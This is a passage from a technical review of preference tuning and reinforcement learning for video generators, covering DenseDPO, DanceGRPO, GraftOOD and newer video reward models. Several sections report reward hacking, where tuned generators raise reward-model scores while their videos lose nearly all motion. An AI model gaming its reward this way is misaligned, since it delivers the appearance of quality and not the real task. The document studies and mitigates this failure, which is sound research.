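Too much training with Flow-DPO made the videos markedly worse, even while raising particular scores. Updating all the weights could degrade the generator or make it collapse, so the team limited the damage by training only small matrices added to the network. The team also suggests mixing in ordinary training on high-quality videos, much as TangoFlux's developers did for sound effects.

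Liu and colleagues also warn that VideoReward is still open to reward hacking because it is differentiable, which makes it easy to manipulate. Differentiability can't be the whole reason, because Flow-DPO never uses the reward's gradient, yet the version with the factor still exploited the reward.

Their other method, Flow-NRG, uses the reward's gradient but doesn't change the generator's weights. At each sampling step except the first, it steers the unfinished video towards a higher score by adding $w\,\frac{t}{1-t}\nabla r(x_t,c)$ to the velocity, where $w$ sets the strength. To avoid decoding every step into pixels, the team trained a separate reward model on noisy compressed videos, reusing the generator's early layers. Users can choose how much each quality counts. With all the weight on text alignment, the guided videos won 70% of comparisons on text alignment but only 46% on motion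 quality. With the weight split between visual and motion quality, they won 86% on visual quality, 93% on motion quality and 27% on text alignment. Flow-DPO with the factor had almost the same three figures, even though its reward included text alignment. Later methods search for good starting noise instead. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) describes a search that uses 480 reward evaluations to improve VideoReward's scores.

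### Reward models since VideoReward

Other teams now widely use VideoReward, including for GRPO, and some have reused its labels. *VR-Thinker* (2025) takes most of its training data from the 182,000 comparisons. Newer reward models often write out their reasoning before scoring, and can learn from far fewer labels.

In *Think, then Score*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who include members of the Kling team, trained a reward model on 22,000 pairs to write out its reasoning before scoring a video. A separate output layer computes the score from the video, the prompt and the written reasoning. On VideoGen-RewardBench, excluding ties, the model judged text alignment correctly in 76.8% of pairs, compared with 72.2% for VideoReward. Its base model is four times as large as VideoReward's, but size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since a version trained without written reasoning reached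 only 58.9%. Flow-DPO with the new reward raised the dynamic degree of a small Wan model from 52.7% to 54.2%, so the tuning did not reduce movement.

Several developers let the criteria depend on the prompt. The model in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) compares two videos under three standard headings and adds others where they matter, such as physical contact in a fight scene. It judged 82.5% of pairs correctly on GenAI-Bench, compared with 73.1% for VideoReward. The model writes out its reasoning, which makes each comparison slower than producing a single score, and the extra time adds up when tuning requires thousands of comparisons. *FIRM-Video* (2026) describes a model trained on scores built from checklists, with each item checked against the video.

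*RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only 480 human-labelled pairs to train a model that writes weighted criteria for each prompt before scoring the video. On a benchmark of film-making qualities, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.38 for VideoReward. VideoReward did better on VideoGen-RewardBench, scoring 76% for visual quality against 66% for RewardVerse.

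The ranking can reverse when models rate a single video instead of choosing between two. *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies on one single-video rating test of 51.6% for VideoReward and 71.6% for a later version of VideoScore. VideoScore was trained on ratings, whereas VideoReward was trained only on judgments of which of two videos is better.

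Higher accuracy on ordinary pairs has not made reward models better at judging order. In tests by Li and colleagues, UnifiedReward-2.0 beat VideoReward on VideoGen-RewardBench by 77.5% to 73.2% but did worse on shuffled clips, at 53%. They then trained VideoReward further on 160,000 pairs that software made by altering or regenerating videos. Its accuracy on shuffled clips rose to 89.5%, though the test used the same kind of shuffling as the training, with new prompts. On VBench-2.0, which people labeled, its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 63.5%. A model trained only on the software-made pairs, with no human comparisons, reached 71.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, within two points of VideoReward.

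## DenseDPO: preference labels for each second of video

People who compare generated videos often pick the slower one, even when guidelines like the Kling team's warn against it. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) from Snap Research, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute ran ordinary DPO on human choices, and the generator's videos looked better but had less motion. The labels were the likely cause, since the team had used no reward model. To fix this, they changed which videos people compared and collected a separate label for each second.

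### Why the slower video tends to win

In ordinary DPO, the generator makes the two videos of a pair from independent noise, so they can differ in layout, camera angle and amount of movement. Suppose the prompt asks for a gymnast doing a cartwheel. In one video the gymnast looks flawless but barely moves. In the other the gymnast completes the cartwheel, but one arm bends backwards halfway through. Most people will choose the first. That label rewards both intact arms and very little movement, and DPO can't separate the two. Current generators make clean slow videos more reliably than clean fast ones, so the same problem recurs in thousands of pairs.

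People don't seem to like slowness for its own sake. When Li and colleagues slowed edited videos by holding every fourth frame, raters preferred the originals in 98% of votes. Held frames also look jerky, so the result may not apply to smooth slow motion, but it fits the idea that raters prefer slow videos for having fewer visible faults. *McSc* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a reward model, whose motion scores correlated negatively with its other quality scores.

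In some pairs, neither video is good. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows three videos for one prompt that all have badly formed limbs, which makes it hard for annotators to pick a winner.

### Two videos from one recording

Wu and colleagues start from a real video $x$ and mix it with two different samples of noise:

$$x^A_\eta=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^A,\qquad x^B_\eta=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^B.$$

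The generator then denoises both. The team drew $\eta$ at random between 0.65 and 0.8. At 0.75, the generator skips the first quarter of its usual steps. Those early steps determine the overall motion, so both videos keep the recording's movement and differ mainly in details such as hands and faces. Both gymnasts now do the same cartwheel, so the annotators can only choose the one whose arms look right. The team calls DPO on such pairs StructuralDPO. Yuan and colleagues had also started from noised real videos for InstructVideo, but they did so to save computation.

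Both copies need the same $\eta$. When the team used different values, the video closer to the recording usually won the comparison. Training then lowered the DPO loss quickly without improving the generator's videos, probably because the two noise levels left statistical traces that were easier to learn than visible quality.

### One label for each second

Because the two videos share their motion, the same moment of the cartwheel occurs at the same time in both, so annotators can compare them second by second. They mark each second as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. In over 60% of pairs, each video won at least one second, so a single label for the whole pair would be partly wrong.

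Let $\Delta_f(x)$ be the generator's squared velocity error on second $f$ of video $x$, minus the reference model's error on the same second. Let $l_f$ be $+1$ if A is better in that second, $-1$ if B is better and 0 for a tie. The DenseDPO loss is

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-w\sum_{f=1}^{F} l_f\,\big[\Delta_f(x^A)-\Delta_f(x^B)\big]\Big),$$

where $w$ is a constant. With a single segment covering the whole clip, this is Flow-DPO. The team's pseudocode differs from the formula. It takes the logarithm separately for each short stretch of video and averages the results, leaving out ties. Written for whole seconds, with $n$ the number of seconds that have a winner, it computes

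$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\frac1n\sum_{f:\,l_f\neq 0}\log\sigma\Big(-w\,l_f\,\big[\Delta_f(x^A)-\Delta_f(x^B)\big]\Big).$$

Suppose that partway through training, the generator favours A by the same margin in all five seconds of a pair, with $-w[\Delta_f(x^A)-\Delta_f(x^B)]=1$ throughout:

| Second | What annotators see | $l_f$ | Loss | Relative strength of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B's hand is blurred | +1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
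| 2 | B's hand is blurred | +1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | both are clean | 0 | none | none |
| 4 | A's arm bends backwards | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 5 | B's face changes shape | +1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

An annotator who had to give one label would probably choose A. Training would then favour A everywhere, including the second in which its arm bends backwards. With a label for each second, training pushes the generator towards B in second 4, and this push is 2.7 times as strong as the push towards A in the others. The first formula also reverses the direction for second 4, but it adds up the margins before taking the logarithm. The three seconds that the generator already gets right then outweigh the one it gets wrong. The sum is $1+1-1+1=2$, so the loss is only 0.13 and all four corrections are equally weak.

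### What the labels bought

The team tuned an in-house flow model that makes five-second videos. Annotators judged 30,000 pairs for ordinary DPO and 30,000 for StructuralDPO, and about 10,000 pairs in each set had a winner. For DenseDPO, they labelled 10,000 of the StructuralDPO pairs second by second, and more than 80% had a winner in at least one second. This took about as much time as giving 30,000 pairs one label each, so DenseDPO needs a third as many labelled videos but no less human work.

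The table shows results on MotionBench, the team's set of 419 prompts about dynamic actions. The scores for text alignment and visual quality come from VisionReward.

| Version | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Text alignment | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 83.7% | 88.2% | 0.261 | 0.112 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.6% | 91.5% | 0.355 | 0.172 |
| StructuralDPO | 80.0% | 91.0% | 0.347 | 0.152 |
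| DenseDPO | 84.7% | 91.6% | 0.359 | 0.179 |

Ordinary DPO improved everything except movement, where the dynamic degree fell from 83.7% to 72.6%. According to *AnimationBench* (2026), a video passes this test if there is enough motion in about a quarter of the sampled moments. With five videos per prompt, about 230 fewer videos passed. The drop doesn't reflect videos that slowed down but still passed. On VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 prompts with difficult motion, ordinary DPO lowered the score less, from 84.2% to 80.3%, while DenseDPO raised it to 85.4%.

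People who compared videos made from the VideoJAM-bench prompts found DenseDPO's much more dynamic than ordinary DPO's and about equal in other respects. They also preferred DenseDPO to StructuralDPO on all four qualities they judged. Viewers can therefore see the restored movement that motion-tracking software measures. But DenseDPO's dynamic degree is only about one point above the untuned generator's, so the method preserves the generator's movement rather than adding more.

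### Why matched pairs alone did worse

StructuralDPO kept more movement than ordinary DPO but scored lower on visual quality and text alignment. One reason is that two versions of the same recording differ little, so the training data are less varied. Because the recording shows what the prompt describes, both versions tend to show it too, so the pairs probably contain little information about following prompts.

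Wu and colleagues give a second reason, which concerns the parts of the picture that the two videos share. Write $e^+$ and $e^-$ for the generator's squared errors on the preferred and rejected videos. DPO changes the weights along

$$\nabla L = C\,\nabla\,(e^+-e^-),\qquad C>0,$$

which lowers the first error and raises the second. Take the gym wall behind the gymnast, which looks the same in both videos and is correct in both. If the errors there were equal, the two effects would roughly cancel. But a deformed arm also disturbs the generator's predictions in the rest of the frame, so the error on the wall is slightly larger in the rejected video. The gradient of a squared error grows with the error. If the predictions are off by 1.0 in the preferred video and 1.1 in the rejected one, the pull towards the correct wall has a strength of 2.0 and the push away from it 2.2. Training then makes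 the generator slightly worse at walls.

To check the premise, the team blurred a central patch in 5,195 real images and measured the errors of Flux, an open image generator. The errors were larger outside the patch too, and they grew with the strength of the blur. The team did not train on these images, so the test doesn't show how much of StructuralDPO's lower quality this effect explains.

DenseDPO drops tied seconds from the loss, but in every second with a winner, the loss still includes content the two videos share, such as the wall. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Generative Details*, also restrict the loss in space. They mask random regions of a real video and have the frozen generator fill them in. The real video is preferred, the refilled one is rejected, and the loss covers only the refilled regions. The method needs no annotators and improved two open generators,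 Wan2.1 and CogVideoX, more than other tuning methods did. Random masks can miss the places where a generator usually fails. For driving videos, *GenLPO* (2026) instead describes choosing regions where fully generated videos contain mismatched objects or inconsistent geometry.

DenseDPO's higher scores could also have come from better labels, since annotators may judge one second of video more accurately than five. To test this, the team merged the labels for each pair into a single majority label and trained StructuralDPO on the result. On VideoJAM-bench, this model scored 0.342 for visual quality, almost the same as with ordinary whole-clip labels (0.341) and well below DenseDPO (0.376). The improvement therefore comes from using the labels second by second.

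### Wrong labels and missing labels

The team also varied the number of labels and deliberately reversed some of them. VisionReward again supplied the scores, including its own score for movement:

| Labels for DenseDPO | Text alignment | Visual quality | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.680 |
| Twice as many | 0.882 | 0.395 | 0.682 |
| Half as many | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.655 |
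| 20% reversed | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.678 |
| 40% reversed | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.668 |

With 20% of the full set of labels reversed, the generator beat the version trained on half the labels on all three scores, so moderate random error did less harm here than losing half the data. With 40% reversed, quality was worse than with half the labels, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the quality of labels may matter more than their quantity. But reversing 40% is a drastic change, because each reversed label cancels a correct one. Reversing a share $\phi$ leaves a net signal of $1-2\phi$, which is 60% of the original for $\phi=0.2$ and 20% for $\phi=0.4$.

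In a smaller experiment with 5,000 pairs, labelling each half-second instead of each second raised the visual quality score from 0.305 to 0.326 but lowered the movement score from 0.655 to 0.643, and it doubled the labelling cost. Half a second may be too short to judge motion. Two-second labels led to worse results than one-second labels on both scores.

### Automatic judges on short and long clips

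Tolerance for some wrong labels matters because automatic judges make many mistakes. The team measured how often several judges agreed with its annotators, leaving out pairs that the annotators called a tie:

| Judge | One-second clips | Five-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 61% | 51% |
| LiFT | 65% | 55% |
| VideoReward | 72% | 60% |
| VisionReward | 72% | 62% |
| GPT o3, whole clip at once | 70% | 53% |
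| GPT o3, majority vote over one-second pieces | 70% | 71% |

GPT o3 is a general-purpose OpenAI model with no special training in judging videos. Its accuracy on whole clips was 53%, barely better than chance, but cutting the clips into pieces made it more accurate than every specialised reward model. The low score on whole clips is probably due to their length. The team gave GPT o3 eight frames per second, so a whole pair came to about 80 images and a one-second pair to 16. The labels for whole clips may also be noisier, because many pairs have a different winner at different moments, but that can't explain the low score, since the majority vote reached 71% on the same labels.

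Ties may also explain some of the whole-clip failures. The team asked for each verdict twice, with the videos in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the answers differed. It may have counted these ties as errors.

GPT o3's one-second verdicts were good enough for training. It labelled all 55,000 pairs that the team could make from its real videos, which took about 550,000 comparisons. DenseDPO trained on these labels scored 0.368 for visual quality and 0.672 for movement, compared with 0.376 and 0.680 with human labels. The GPT o3 version used 5.5 times as many pairs as the human-labelled version, so the result doesn't mean that a GPT o3 label is as useful as a human one. StructuralDPO trained on GPT o3's whole-clip verdicts scored only 0.284 for visual quality.

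These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones handle longer clips better. *VR-Thinker*, whose reward model can request extra frames before it decides, reports 80.5% accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench and 79.6% on the longest tenth of the benchmark's videos. On the same two measures, an earlier reward model, UnifiedReward, fell from 78.6% to 72.2%. In *WorldReward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pairs of twelve-second videos in which a camera moves through a scene, and counted ties as a third answer. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 80% of pairs for appearance and 69% for motion, compared with 61% and 40% for VideoReward. Their own judge, which works on pieces of about two seconds and takes a vote, as in the GPT o3 test, reached 81% and 73%. They also trained it on checked examples, so its lead over GPT-5.5 isn't due to the voting alone. Both papers' figures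 come from comparing videos by different generators, which are often easier to tell apart than two versions of one recording.

Automated judges still have trouble with frame order. In the IsoVRBench tests, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 preferred an original video to its shuffled version in 59% of pairs, and that giving it more frames made it less accurate. Cutting clips into one-second pieces can't help, because a judge that sees one second at a time can't notice that two events are in the wrong order. DenseDPO avoids this problem because both videos follow the order of the recording.

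A judge can also inherit the annotators' bias. Wu and colleagues compared 10,000 generated videos with frozen copies made by repeating one frame, and VisionReward preferred the frozen copy about 70% of the time. VideoReward did so only about 18 to 20% of the time. VisionReward combines its separate scores using weights fitted to people's overall choices, which correlated negatively with movement. VideoReward takes a plain average of its scores, which only partly hides the problem. Li and colleagues found that, on edited videos, VideoReward's motion score alone was higher on average for frozen copies than for the originals.

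### The need for real footage

Every DenseDPO pair starts from a real video with a matching description. The team filtered its 55,000 videos for quality and motion, and excluded cartoons, special effects, slow motion and scenes with more than five main subjects. The tuned generator can make a video of a panda breakdancing in a neon-lit alley, as an example on the project page shows. But no real recording of that scene exists, so annotators can't use this kind of pair to directly correct the generator's mistakes on such prompts.

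The recording also supplies the motion, so the pairs contain few of the mistakes that a generator makes when it invents movement from pure noise. GPT o3 still failed to interpret complex actions such as cartwheels and tennis, partly because one second is too short to show them in full. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing more variation by using an image-to-video generator to make both videos from the same starting picture. They also suggest changing the prompt slightly for one video so that the pair can be labelled without an annotator, much as Tango 2's developers did with captions for sound.

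Training was as fragile as the Kling team had found with Flow-DPO, so Wu and colleagues also trained only small matrices added to the model, and they stopped early.

Other developers correct the bias without real footage. *McSc* gives a pair less weight in the DPO loss if the preferred video has little motion. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) describes ranking models trained on 82,000 pairs, including about 10,000 in which the rejected video was artificially slowed. Both videos in these pairs have equally good frames, so the ranking models can learn to prefer normal speed only from the motion.

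## Reinforcement learning on video generators and the loss of motion

DPO trains a video generator on pairs that people or software have already ranked. In GRPO, the generator makes new videos throughout training, and a reward model scores them. In May 2025, two teams adapted GRPO from language models to flow-based generators, in methods called DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to video as well as images, and later studies often use its method as a baseline. But in several experiments with learned rewards, the score rose while the videos became nearly still, an effect known as motion collapse.

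### Adding randomness to flow sampling

GRPO makes the denoising steps behind a good video more likely and those behind a bad one less likely, so every step needs a probability. Ordinary flow sampling doesn't provide one. To go from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$, the sampler computes

$$x_s=x_t+(t-s)\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c),$$

and the same starting noise always gives the same video. Xue and colleagues add fresh noise at each step and remove a little of the estimated old noise to make up for it:

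$$x_s=x_t+(t-s)\Big(v_\theta-\frac{\eta^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon_\theta\Big)+\eta\sqrt{t-s}\;\xi .$$

Here $\xi$ is the fresh noise, $\eta$ sets its strength, and $\hat\epsilon_\theta=x_t-(1-t)v_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of the noise still in the clip. With small enough steps, the clips at each noise level have the same distribution as under ordinary sampling. Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian, so its probability can be computed, as in DDPO.

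Xue and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.3. With 25 equal steps, each step then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 1 for the initial pure noise. In their tests on an image generator, less noise made training much less effective, and more noise sometimes left visible grain in the tuned generator's pictures. They added the noise only during training and evaluated the results with ordinary sampling.

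Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, argue that too much noise is especially harmful for video. It pushes the unfinished clip away from anything the generator learned to produce, which causes jitter and makes the reward model's scores less reliable. Flow-GRPO varies the noise strength with the noise level, as $\eta\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, but uses the value at the start of a step for the whole step. The correct variance is an integral over the step:

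$$\int_s^t \eta^2\,\frac{u}{1-u}\,du=\eta^2\Big[\log\frac{1-s}{1-t}-(t-s)\Big].$$

For a step from 0.90 to 0.86, Flow-GRPO adds noise with variance $0.36\,\eta^2$, about a fifth more than the correct $0.30\,\eta^2$. DanceGRPO doesn't have this error because its noise strength is constant.

Zheng and colleagues' method, SAGE-GRPO, uses the correct variance. It also replaces the reference model with the current generator at regular intervals, so the KL penalty limits recent changes rather than the total change since the start of training. In a study with 29 evaluators, its videos won 76% of comparisons on motion quality against DanceGRPO and 79% against Flow-GRPO. The generator that made these videos was trained with extra weight on text alignment. When all three VideoReward scores had equal weight, a rival method reached a higher total reward. SAGE-GRPO also balances the size of updates across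 noise levels, so the study doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the corrected variance.

### From four scores to four advantages

Xue and colleagues used VideoReward's scores for visual quality and motion quality as the reward for HunyuanVideo, Tencent's open video generator. They left out VideoReward's text-alignment score because it was too unstable. They calculated an advantage for each score separately and added the two advantages.

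Suppose the prompt asks for a dog leaping to catch a frisbee, and the generator makes four videos:

| Video | Visual score | Motion score | Visual advantage | Motion advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharp picture, but the dog hardly moves | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 2.68 |
| B: the dog leaps and catches the frisbee, slightly blurred | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| C: the dog leaps, but jerkily | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
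| D: the dog's legs merge in mid-air | 3.0 | 0.8 | −1.41 | −1.26 | −2.68 |

The visual scores have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.71, while the motion scores have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.32. Adding the raw scores would give visual quality more than twice as much weight as motion, because the visual scores vary more. Dividing each score by its standard deviation gives the two equal weight.

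Training then makes the steps that produced A much more likely, even though the dog never leaps. The reward can't penalise the missing leap because neither score depends on the prompt. B, the only video that matches the prompt, gets less than a quarter of A's advantage.

Each of A's denoising steps gets the same advantage, 2.68, from the early steps that fix the dog's pose to the late ones that sharpen its fur. Xue and colleagues found they didn't need to train on every step, and used a random 60%. In a test on still images, the first 30% of steps mattered most, but training on those alone gave worse results than training on every step.

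All videos in a group also start from the same noise and differ only through the noise added later. When the videos started from different noise, training became unstable and led to reward hacking. Xue and colleagues don't explain this, but a likely reason is that some starting noise leads to better videos. A video's advantage would then partly reflect its starting noise rather than the steps that training can change.

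They also left out the KL penalty because it made little difference in their tests. But in their examples from an image generator, different starting noise tended to give similar pictures after tuning.

### The gains on HunyuanVideo

Training used 64 graphics processors. Each round requires 384 videos at the listed settings of 32 prompts and 12 outputs per prompt. The visual score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion score from 1.37 to 3.85, which the paper reports as gains of 56% and 181%.

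These percentages are misleading because VideoReward was trained on comparisons, so its scores have no natural zero. Measured in points, the two gains are almost equal, at 2.52 and 2.48. Both gains are also in scores that training optimised. A comparison on 200 prompts, in which human artists preferred the tuned videos, is better evidence. The paper doesn't report how much the videos moved.

### Rewards that rise as motion disappears

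*GraftOOD* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of motion under three reinforcement learning methods. Each method tuned a small version of Wan, another open video generator, with the image scorer HPSv3 as the reward. One is a variant of GRPO that trains on a single denoising step per video. The other two, DiffusionNFT and FlowAWR, adjust the generator's predicted velocities directly and need no step probabilities.

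| Version | HPSv3 (the reward) | VideoReward, motion score | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4.70 | −0.34 | 48.6% |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | −0.43 | 28.7% |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 0.21 | 14.2% |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 0.47 | 4.9% |

Motion decreased as reward increased. After training with FlowAWR, only about one video in twenty still counted as moving. This fits the proof that some still video scores at least as high as any given moving one if the score is averaged over frames. Fu and colleagues averaged only the best 30% of frames, which should reduce the penalty for blurred frames in the middle of a movement, but motion still collapsed.

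VideoReward's motion score rose as the videos came to a near standstill, so developers couldn't have used it to detect the loss of motion. Fu and colleagues also used this score as the reward, and again it rose while the dynamic degree fell. Xue and colleagues optimised this score and one other, so their gain of 2.48 points doesn't show that HunyuanVideo's movement improved.

Some of the lost movement may have been flicker or distortion, but that would explain the drop from 48.6% to 4.9% only if nearly all of the original movement was faulty.

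### The held-frame test

In their study of video editing, Li and colleagues tested whether reward models give videos lower scores when motion is removed. Each model scored every edited video alongside three altered versions, one with each frame doubled, one with each frame held for four, and one frozen. A model fails when an altered version gets the highest score. A model that chose at random would fail 75% of the time, because three of the four candidates are altered.

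| Scorer | An altered version scored highest | Original scored above the version with doubled frames |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score for text match, likeness to the source and frame consistency | 97% | 6% |
| VideoScore | 80% | 58% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% | 35% |
| VideoReward, motion score alone | 98% | 11% |
| Motion-aware reward model | 0% | 100% |

VideoScore and VideoReward were about as accurate as random choice. The combined score and VideoReward's motion score were much less accurate, so they tended to be higher for videos with less motion. General-purpose models can also miss mild slowing. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the original videos an average of 5.29 out of 7, the versions with doubled frames 5.38 and the frozen versions 3.71.

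Li and colleagues also examined the features of their reward model before they added motion as an input. A simple classifier trained on these features distinguished original videos from frozen ones with 96% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 53% when distinguishing originals from videos with doubled frames. The features therefore contained enough information to detect a complete freeze, but little usable information about slower movement.

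Tuning a video editor on the combined score with reward gradients caused the 61% loss of motion, though it also improved the match to the text. The 61% covers only the edits that had real movement to begin with, and the loss over all edits was 28%. The group with real movement probably contained just six videos, since the reported p-value of 0.016 is what six wins out of six would give.

The same reward increased motion by 19% in a second generator, CogVideoX, whereas tuning CogVideoX on VideoScore reduced motion by 42%. A bias in the reward model therefore doesn't determine the result on its own. The team saw no comparable loss of motion when they used the combined score only to choose among finished edits. None of the natural candidates was as still as the altered versions, so the score's bias towards stillness could have little effect on the choice.

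### Giving the reward model motion as an input

The motion-aware reward model in the table receives the differences between neighbouring frames as well as the frames themselves:

$$\Delta_k=\tanh(i_{k+1}-i_k),$$

where $i_k$ is frame $k$. If a video shows every frame twice, every second difference is exactly zero. Without this input, the same training left the model at 47% on videos with doubled frames, which is no better than chance.

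The model also detected forms of slowing that were absent from its training. In 95% of cases, it ranked the original above a version slowed fivefold with blended frames. When Li and colleagues tuned the first editor using this model, motion changed by 1% instead of falling by 61%, and in CogVideoX it rose by 9%.

Training only on altered videos specialized the model in detecting slowed motion, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with human quality ratings. Li and colleagues added a loss that kept the scores close to those of the original reward model, which raised the correlation to 0.57. The model has 32 billion parameters, compared with VideoReward's two billion. Its size matters for GRPO, which must score every video in every group, but the team tested the model only with reward gradients.

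### Criteria that depend on the prompt

Wang and colleagues preserved motion without a special input. They trained the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan with GRPO, using their reward model UnifiedReward-Flex, which adds prompt-specific headings to three standard ones. The generator made six videos per prompt, the reward model compared all 15 pairs, and each video's reward was based on the share of the other five that it beat. Training gave a weight of 0.7 to the win rate under the standard headings and 0.3 to the win rate in the overall verdict, which is the only part the added headings affect.

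| Reward for GRPO | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.6% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| VideoReward | 41.6% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 58.3% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 70.8% | 96.9% | 99.0% |

VideoReward clearly reduced motion, whereas the drop of 0.3 points with UnifiedReward-Think was negligible. The team developed UnifiedReward-Flex from UnifiedReward-Think. Both models reason before judging, but UnifiedReward-Think applies a fixed list of criteria, while UnifiedReward-Flex adapts its criteria to the prompt. The comparison suggests that reasoning was enough to preserve motion and that criteria suited to the prompt increased it. The two models also differ in their training data, so the criteria may not explain the whole increase.

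Smoothness and consistency rose along with the dynamic degree, so the extra movement is probably not just jitter. However, the dynamic degree of the newer Wan2.2 rose only from 80.0% to 80.5%. Its videos already had more motion, which may have left less to improve.

### Retraining the reward model during tuning

Tuning also moves the generator's output away from the videos that the reward model was trained on. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this with a reward model that scores unfinished, compressed videos. It reuses the generator's early layers, so it can score each video without decoding it into pixels. They kept the reward model fixed and used its gradient to tune the small version of Wan. After 1,000 updates, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while the number of moving videos fell from 49 to 20 out of 72. Subject consistency also rose, as it would if the videos were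 becoming still.

Their method, CoRE, updates the reward model ten times for each update of the generator. Each update of the reward model uses a preferred video $x^+$ and a rejected video $x^-$ from a fixed collection, along with a new video $\hat x$ from the generator:

$$L_{\text{reward}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x^+)-r(\hat x)\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(r(x^+)-r(x^-)\big).$$

The first term keeps the reward model up to date with the generator's current output. The second trains the model to tell good videos from bad ones within the collection, so it can't succeed just by recognising which videos are generated.

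The generator then minimises

$$\max\big(0,\;r(x^+)-r(\hat x)\big)$$

plus two other terms. One pulls the internal features of its video towards those of the preferred video, and the other is the ordinary training loss. Once the generated video scores as high as the preferred one, the first term is zero and there is nothing to gain from a higher score. This was the case in 44% of the generator's updates.

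Retraining the reward model did not by itself prevent the loss of motion. In a run that retrained it but gave the generator a fixed target score and no pull towards the preferred video's features, the dynamic degree rose to 90% but fell to 19% by step 750. With the full method, it rose from 68% before tuning to 87% at step 600. Because step 600 is earlier than step 750, this result does not rule out a later collapse.

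The extra motion came with a drop in subject consistency from 96.4% to 92.9% and in VBench's image quality score from 67.9 to 64.4. Most of the motion seems to come from imitation rather than from the reward, since the dynamic degree stayed at 69% with the relative target but no pull on the features. Su and colleagues explain that the pull makes the generator copy the camera and object movement of the preferred video for the same prompt. The result therefore depends on how good the movement is in the preferred videos.

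### Adding videos from other generators to the group

Fu and colleagues use imitation more openly. Their method, GraftOOD, replaces some of the videos in a GRPO-style group with videos from other generators, including Kling, Seedance, Veo and Sora 2. They collected 9,588 such videos for 2,397 prompts. In the main experiment, one in six groups contained four of these videos and four new ones from the generator being tuned.

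The usual policy gradient can't learn from the added videos, because it needs the probability of every denoising step and nobody has a record of the steps that produced them. GraftOOD therefore builds on FlowAWR, which needs only finished videos. It adds new noise to each video and trains the generator towards the velocity

$$v_{\text{old}}+A_i\,(u_i-v_{\text{old}}),\qquad A_i=\frac{e^{R_i/\gamma}}{\mathrm{mean}_j\,e^{R_j/\gamma}}-1,$$

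where $u_i$ is the velocity that leads to video $i$, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of a slightly older copy of the generator, $R_i$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly differences in reward count. A positive $A_i$ moves the prediction towards the video and a negative one moves it away. For the added videos, Fu and colleagues set $A_i$ to 1. The older prediction then cancels out, and the generator simply learns to imitate the video. The added videos don't affect the other videos' advantages.

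With GraftOOD, the dynamic degree was 44.4%, compared with 4.9% for FlowAWR alone and 48.6% before tuning. The HPSv3 score was 7.3, below FlowAWR's 8.1 but above the untuned generator's 4.7. Using the added videos in half of the groups raised the dynamic degree to 48.7% but lowered the HPSv3 and VisionReward scores. Using two added videos per group instead of four lowered the dynamic degree to 31.4% and raised HPSv3 to 7.6. Developers therefore have to decide how much of the reward score to give up to preserve motion.

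Fu and colleagues caution that more motion is not necessarily better. They also added the same videos to Flash-GRPO. This version had the highest dynamic degree of all, 58.3%, but in one of its videos a basketball player's body loses its shape, which may have raised the score.

GraftOOD also needs better videos to imitate. This suits a small open generator, but the developers of a leading one would have to use real footage or the generator's own best output.

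### Combining several rewards

Adding a second reward can reduce the bias of the first. When Fu and colleagues added an optical flow reward to HPSv3, the dynamic degree still fell, but by less than with HPSv3 alone. Xue and colleagues saw a similar problem with images. Training on an earlier version of HPS alone gave pictures an unnatural, oily look. Adding a score for text match made them look more natural, but the HPS score rose less.

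But several rewards can also conflict. In *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the small version of Wan with DanceGRPO on all three VideoReward scores. Text alignment rose from −1.91 to −1.17 and motion quality improved slightly, but visual quality fell from 3.45 to 3.41. They also observed that scores within a group become more alike during training, which makes GRPO's updates noisier.

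Their remedy, TaRoS, changes the weight of each score from group to group. To see whether a score still separates the $G$ videos in a group, it computes

$$S(\mathbf r)=\frac{\sqrt G-\|\mathbf r\|_1/\|\mathbf r\|_2}{\sqrt G-1},$$

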